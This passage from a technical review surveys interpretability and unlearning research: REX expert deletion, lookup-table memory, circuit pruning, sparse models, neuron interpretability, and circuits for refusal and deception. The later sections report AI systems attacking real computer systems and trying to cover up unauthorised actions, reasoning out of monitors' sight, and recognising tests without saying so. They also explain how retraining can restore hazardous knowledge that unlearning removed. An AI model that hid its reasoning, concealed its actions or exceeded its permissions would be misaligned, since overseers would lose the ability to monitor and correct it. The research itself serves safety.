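2. Continue training. Hazardous text changes only the target experts. General text changes only the original experts, with the target experts switched off. The router, which assigns tokens to experts, learns to send hazardous text to the target experts.
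3. Delete the target experts and apply a light round of RMU to what remains.
4. Put the target experts back, fine-tune the whole model on ordinary instructions, and delete them again before release.

The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on WMDP biology, in percent. The fine-tuning used 250 million tokens, with life-science material removed.

| | WMDP before fine-tuning | WMDP after fine-tuning | MMLU after fine-tuning |
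|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 84.0 | 82.2 |
| Target experts deleted, no RMU | 62.9 | – | – |
| Same RMU clean-up alone | 41.6 | 78.8 | 82.0 |
| Deletion and RMU, then fine-tuning | 32.4 | 63.0 | 79.4 |
| Deletion and RMU, target experts back during fine-tuning | 32.4 | 42.8 | 78.7 |

Jin and colleagues compared REX with nine unlearning methods. The strongest before fine-tuning was RMU with its own settings, which rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, while REX ended at 42.8%. (Another method, NPO, finished slightly lower than RMU at 76.0%, but only because it had removed little and so had little to lose.)

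REX needs RMU because deleting the target experts removes only about a third of the model's score above guessing. The method copies hazardous knowledge into new experts and relies on the old copy fading as training continues without it, but the fading is incomplete. Some of the knowledge also lies in attention layers and other shared weights that the second stage doesn't change. REX turns the model into something like model B in the eight-neuron example, with two copies of each fact, and deletes one of them.

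The deleted experts did hold specific knowledge. In another model, Intern-S2, deleting the target experts lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of random original experts lowered it only to 78.9%.

Jin and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the target experts store the knowledge, because putting them back in the cleaned-up Qwen model raises the biology score from 32.4% to 80.8%. But before the clean-up, the same experts made a difference of only 18.9 points. In Gemma 4, the clean-up increased the difference from 6 points to 37.4. The clean-up did not change the target experts, so they cannot have gained knowledge from it. They may have become the only usable copy of the knowledge, or they may provide a way around the layers that RMU scrambled, letting later layers use knowledge those layers already held.

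The fine-tuning results also depend on whether the target experts are attached during fine-tuning. The score is 42.8% when the developer fine-tunes the model with them attached, so that they absorb any hazardous knowledge that returns, and then deletes them. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the model without its target experts, the score rose to 63.0%, almost exactly where deletion alone had left it. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions had apparently undone the whole RMU clean-up. Anyone who downloads the public model will be fine-tuning it without those experts, so 63.0% is the better guide to what they could recover. That is still well below the 78.8% that the model reached with RMU alone.

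REX also harms neighbouring knowledge. In Intern-S2, the version with deletion and clean-up scored 68.2% on the MMLU subjects closest to biology, compared with 85.8% for RMU alone. On all other subjects, the two versions scored within a point of each other. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that deletion removes knowledge that RMU only suppresses. They may be right, but the released model would still know less about medicine.

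### A lookup table for short phrases

These methods divide up ordinary weights. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Chinese company DeepSeek, instead gave a model a separate memory. They argue that ordinary models waste several early layers on recognising names and stock phrases, which could be looked up in a table.

Their module, Engram, takes the last few tokens, such as "Marie Curie", and standardises details like capital letters. It then applies a fixed formula, called a hash, that turns the phrase into several addresses in a large table. The model fetches the vectors stored there and combines them into a key k and a value v. It adds the value to the residual stream in proportion to how well the key matches the current context h:

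addition = α × v, where α = σ(h · k / √d)

Here σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, d is the length of the vectors, and h and k are first rescaled to a standard size. If the phrase means something else in this context, α should be close to zero and the table has little effect. (A short smoothing step over neighbouring tokens follows.)

Cheng and colleagues varied how much of a mixture-of-experts model's spare capacity, the weights that are inactive for any given token, went to such a table. With the total number of weights and the computation per token fixed, loss was lowest when the table had 20–25% of this capacity. Giving it much more did harm, because a table cannot replace computation. A model with 27 billion weights and an Engram table beat one of the same size without it by 3.4 points on MMLU, 2.4 points on mathematics and 5.0 points on BBH, a set of reasoning problems.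 Since the table's addresses depend only on the input tokens, the computer can fetch entries ahead of time from ordinary memory, and a table of 100 billion weights slowed the model by less than 3%.

The fixed addresses could help with removing knowledge because a developer can calculate which entries a pathogen's name uses, without the searching that causal tracing or pruning requires. However, erasing those entries could also affect unrelated phrases, which sometimes share an address. A hazardous procedure also takes more than a few tokens to describe, so the table may hold the names of the ingredients while the method is stored elsewhere.

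The larger gains on reasoning also suggest that the table supports abilities well beyond recalling facts. Cheng and colleagues attribute these gains to early layers no longer having to piece names together, which leaves more of the network free for harder work. Engram's training also doesn't stop the rest of the network from learning the same facts as the table. To keep the only copy in the table, a developer would have to add a rule like SGTM's, which prevents chosen text from changing the other weights.

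## Circuit studies: whether safety-relevant behaviour can be isolated

Some researchers start from a single behaviour, such as closing a quotation mark, and look for the circuit behind it, meaning the smallest set of components and connections that carries it out. If refusing a harmful request or deceiving a user had a small circuit of its own, a developer could monitor, repair or remove that circuit. The circuits researchers have traced in most detail so far carry out much simpler behaviours.

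### How pruning finds a circuit

A circuit consists of nodes, such as neurons or attention heads, and the edges that connect them. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a component receives input from all the components in earlier layers. To cut the edge from A to B, an experimenter changes only what B receives:

input to B = Σ (m × current output of A + (1 − m) × average output of A), summed over all earlier components A

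Here m is 1 if the edge stays and 0 if the experimenter cuts it. If A's output is 7 on this prompt and 4 on average, cutting the edge gives B a 4 on every prompt, while other components still receive the 7. A pruning algorithm can give each edge its own m and train these values without changing the model's weights. The training minimises the error on the chosen task plus a penalty for each edge kept. Bhaskar and colleagues prune edges in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, but most of the studies below delete whole nodes, which is simpler.

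Experimenters usually freeze a component at its average instead of setting it to zero, because other parts of the model may rely on a constant it supplies. The super weight in LLaMA-7B, for example, produces the same large value whatever the prompt. Freezing that value at its average would do no harm, so the super weight might not appear in any circuit even though the model fails without it. A circuit therefore does its task while the rest of the network supplies average values, and is not a complete small model.

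A circuit is sufficient if it produces the behaviour when everything else is frozen. It is necessary if the behaviour disappears when only the circuit is frozen. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measure both with one formula:

share of behaviour left = (score − score with everything frozen) / (score of intact model − score with everything frozen)

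In their main task, the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is", and the score is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two verbs. Suppose the intact model prefers "are" by 5 points and has no preference when everything is frozen. If the circuit alone gives 4.5 points, the share is 0.9. If the rest of the model gives 0.5 points without the circuit, the share is 0.1. A perfect circuit would score 1 on the first test and 0 on the second. Both tests are needed, because a circuit can pass one and fail the other:

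| What the circuit contains | Share left with only the circuit active | Share left with only the circuit frozen |
|---|---|---|
| The whole mechanism | 1 | 0 |
| One of two interchangeable copies | 1 | 1 |
| Half of a mechanism that needs both halves | 0 | 0 |

Arora and colleagues applied these tests to Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model, meaning that nearly all its weights are nonzero. About 200 of its roughly 459,000 MLP neurons came close to a perfect score on both tests. This count leaves out the attention heads' contribution. On questions that require finding a city's state and then that state's capital, they found small sets of neurons for the intermediate step and could change the model's answer by changing those neurons.

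The size of a circuit depends heavily on how researchers look for it. Arora and colleagues found circuits about 100 times larger when they used the outputs of MLP blocks as nodes than when they used the neurons inside the blocks. A better way of scoring the neurons made the neuron-based circuits even smaller.

### Components that take over

The second row of the table describes a model with a backup, like the attention heads in the work that Hochman and colleagues cite. Such a backup is easy to miss. Suppose head 1 adds 5 points to the right answer, and head 2 adds 4 points only when head 1 adds nothing. An algorithm that scores components in the intact model gives head 1 a 5 and head 2 a 0, so it returns a circuit containing only head 1, which passes the sufficiency test. Freezing head 1 then lowers the score only from 5 to 4, even though head 1 contributed all 5 points in the intact model.

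The necessity test reveals the problem because four-fifths of the behaviour survives. In Arora and colleagues' experiment almost none of it survived, so the other MLP neurons could not replace the 200 neurons as a backup. But matching a verb to its subject is a simple skill, and more complicated behaviours may still have backups.

### Training a model with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make circuits easier to find by training models in which almost every weight is zero. They trained small GPT-2-style models on Python code and, after each step, kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell gradually from all of the weights to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero. A neuron with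 few connections cannot easily spread one concept over many dimensions of the residual stream, so training favours compact arrangements.

They tested the models on 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they gave every node an on-off switch and trained the switches to use as few nodes as possible while reaching a target loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits from dense models with a similar loss on ordinary code. Freezing a circuit's few nodes severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

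Some of the 16-fold difference may come from how edges are counted. The pruning method deletes only nodes, so in a dense model every remaining neuron keeps an edge to every remaining dimension of the residual stream. Ten neurons that each read ten dimensions have 100 edges, but if each reads only two, they have 20. Pruning the dense models' edges directly might have narrowed the gap.

The clearest circuit closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It works in four steps:

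1. When the model reads the opening mark, two neurons in the first MLP block respond. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects that there is a mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
2. Both values stay in the residual stream at that position.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head in layer 10 gives most weight to the position where the detector is active.
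4. The head copies the type from there to the current position. A positive value makes a double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single mark more likely.

The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the network, and 32 of those play no part in this task. Tests of sufficiency and necessity don't measure what else a component does. Deleting the circuit would stop the model from matching quotation marks, but it could also damage whatever the other 32 edges support. Isolating a behaviour therefore requires a third test, which measures how much the deletion harms the model's other behaviours.

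A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head applies a threshold to the average. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with 2 open brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2, and the model correctly writes two. If the list grows to 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.1, and the model would be expected to write one by mistake. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of mistake from the circuit, then found it in both the intact model and dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence for the circuit than a good score on the task used to find it.

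This circuit is less tidy than the first. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the simple description leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that take part.

### The cost, and a bridge to ordinary models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. For a model of fixed size, having fewer nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Adding weights while keeping the same number nonzero makes the circuits smaller and the model more capable, but Gao and colleagues have not kept the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They doubt that sparse models will ever be as efficient as dense ones, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way.

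They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer. A "bridge" before each attention and MLP block translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. During training, they switched from one model to the other partway through the calculation and penalised any change in the final prediction.

To test the bridges, Gao and colleagues gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they set the channel that records the type of mark to the value it would have for a single one. They then translated that change across the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations, which made the dense model much more likely to write a single mark. In another task, a similar change made the dense model more likely to end a line with a colon, but the effect was weaker. The dense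 model evidently has some counterpart to each channel. However, they chose both channels by hand, and the dense model had only four layers.

### Reading single weights

A circuit describes what a component does in one task, but the component may do something different in other tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, look for a short description of when a single weight matters in any text. They delete the weight, find the tokens where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model propose rules that cover those tokens, such as "the text contains a word for speaking". They test each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it doesn't.

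Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss from 3.000 to 3.010. Restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 3.002, which recovers 80% of the damage. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 3.009, which recovers 10%. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, or 0.8, and a weight passes if the score is at least 0.75. The rule can apply to at most half of all tokens, because a rule that always applied would recover all the damage without explaining what the weight does.

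The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. For the last column, the score had to hold reliably across ten text samples not used to write the rule.

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4 | 9.6 |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 13.2 | 1.5 |
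| Pythia with 70 million weights (dense) | 12.0 | 0.4 |

Sparse training makes weights much easier to describe, but even in the best model about 85% of the nonzero weights failed the stricter test. The dense models scored low, but their knowledge may still have readable structure in neurons or in directions made up of many weights.

Pythia's fall from 12.0% to 0.4% also shows how easily a search can produce wrong explanations. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare the problem to a brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistics picked out parts of a dead salmon's brain that seemed to respond to photographs of people. They report that many methods for explaining neural networks, including some based on ablation and other interventions, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.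 They argue that researchers should test each explanation against explicit alternatives, which few circuit studies do.

### Splitting a finished model's weights

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, get sparse connections without training a sparse model. They replace a weight matrix W from a finished model with the product of two matrices that consist largely of zeros:

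W ≈ A × B

A row of new units sits between A and B. Each unit reads a few of the layer's inputs through A and writes to a few of its outputs through B. An algorithm chooses A and B to change the layer's outputs on sample text as little as possible, within a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries. The experimenter can then fix individual units at their average values and run the usual tests.

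Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, leaving about 32% as many nonzero weights. After further training on 16 million tokens, the modified model had a loss of 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch using Gao and colleagues' method had a loss of 3.45, but it was trained on 2.9 billion tokens, about 140 times as many as the whole decomposition used. The two models' circuits were similar in size on two tasks, one of which was completing a date range with a later year.

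On the other two tasks, freezing the selected units in the sparse-trained model hardly hurt performance and sometimes improved it. One of these tasks is to identify who received something in a sentence that names two people. Other components may have compensated, or the scoring may have picked the wrong units. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but in either case, someone who tested only whether the units were sufficient would be misled.

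Yan and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model, and found smaller circuits than two competing methods did. They replaced only one matrix and left the rest of the model running normally, so the result shows how compactly that matrix can do its part of a task, not that the whole behaviour can be isolated. They also warn that the units interact and don't always have a single meaning.

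### The dispute over neurons

In October 2026 Cammarata argued that most ordinary neurons are clear enough to study, contrary to the belief that led to work on sparse models and new units. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

On this account, neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs usually started with one job that expanded during training. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think that the network had combined these things arbitrarily, as superposition predicts. But because each job developed from an earlier one, deleting such a neuron should mostly damage related things.

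Two other studies support much of this. Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues wrote descriptions of neurons and gave them to another model. Using only these descriptions, that model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate a neuron or was random text. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap focused on what a neuron adds to the residual stream, whereas earlier researchers had mostly studied what activates it. They found that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once, and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Researchers can therefore compare neurons in different parts of a model more easily than they had assumed.

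inneratom-ai objects that part of the tidiness may come from the choice of model. Each expert in a mixture-of-experts model receives only certain tokens, which can make its neurons look selective. In two such models, sorting the same tokens into groups by similarity made the neurons look almost as selective as the model's own router did. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

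Even if nearly every neuron has only one function, an ability can still need thousands of them. Suppose a model has 100,000 neurons and 1,000 abilities, and each ability uses 2,000 neurons. The average neuron then contributes to 20 abilities (1,000 × 2,000 / 100,000). For example, a neuron whose only function is to signal that a closing bracket is due helps with Python, JavaScript, algebra and academic references. Deleting all the neurons that Python uses would therefore damage many other abilities, even if each deleted neuron had a clear description.

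This may be why Michaud and colleagues found no separate set of Python neurons. It also reconciles Cammarata's estimate with inneratom-ai's finding that predicting a token requires many neurons. Clean neurons make a model easier to interpret without making its abilities easier to remove.

### Refusal, honesty and deception

Circuit methods work best when the behaviour is a choice between two tokens and the experimenter can write many pairs of prompts that differ in one detail. Among safety-relevant behaviours, refusal comes closest to meeting these conditions, since the start of a reply often determines whether the model refuses or answers, and an experimenter can pair harmful requests with harmless ones. But the paired requests will also differ in subject, so a circuit that distinguishes them may partly detect the subject.

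Honesty is harder to study because a model that gives a false answer may be lying or may not know the truth, and the experimenter has to establish which before looking for a circuit. Models may also use different components to deceive in different ways, such as flattering a user, playing a dishonest character or hiding a failed task. Zhou and colleagues found partly different neurons for multiple-choice and written answers, and a circuit found with one set of lies could similarly fail to cover the rest.

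For future work, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model on a narrow range of text about refusal, deception or goal-seeking, as an alternative that takes fewer resources than explaining a whole model. They warn that circuits for complex behaviour would be very large, and that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

### A switch and the knowledge behind it

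Safety training can depend on a small part of a model. This is less surprising if one distinguishes what triggers a behaviour from the knowledge and skill that the behaviour uses. Whether to refuse is a yes-or-no decision, so one bit can represent its outcome. Recognising which requests are harmful takes far more, but a model needs that understanding for many other purposes and learns much of it in pretraining. The knowledge needed to answer a dangerous question might take thousands of bits, which by the capacity figures cannot fit in a few weights.

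A small refusal circuit therefore doesn't mean that the hazardous knowledge is in one place, or that it is gone when the model refuses. Refusal and knowledge can also fail separately. For example, 4-bit rounding left a LLaMA model's knowledge intact but sharply lowered its resistance to jailbreaks. A small circuit is easier for developers to inspect, but it makes refusal less robust, because damage to a few components could expose all the knowledge the model would otherwise withhold.

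The same distinction applies to unwanted behaviour. To deceive someone, a model needs to know the truth, predict what the person will believe and write convincingly. It needs the same skills to teach, write fiction and spot fraud. If a developer found and removed a mechanism that triggers deception, these skills would remain, and later training might lead the model to use them to deceive again.

Results from Shone and Dunlap are consistent with this. They compared models deliberately trained to have hidden behaviours with the original versions, and found that the extra training had reused functions that neurons already had from pretraining. Their study of unlearning found that methods whose effects generalise appear to work like a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes what a model does. On this account, unlearning often blocks access to hazardous knowledge instead of removing it, which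 would explain why a little retraining can bring the knowledge back.

A component can be useful for monitoring or steering a behaviour even if it can't be removed without affecting other functions. A monitor needs only some internal sign that the behaviour is under way, and the component that provides it may also serve other functions. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons they had chosen without training detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

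### Anthropic's shift away from full explanation

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break models into understandable components and describe how those components interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable.

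Lindsey also gives reasons based on how recent models behave. Developers have relied on models' written reasoning to catch problems, but models increasingly reason without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so, and can't wait for a full account of its circuits.

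Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, describing it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) as a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly and measuring progress by experiment.

The new tools largely bypass circuits. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a model together. The first turns the activations at one point in the network into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct them from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations. Anthropic used these descriptions when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output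 did not mention this.

Such a description can reveal a hidden belief without locating the components that produced it. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
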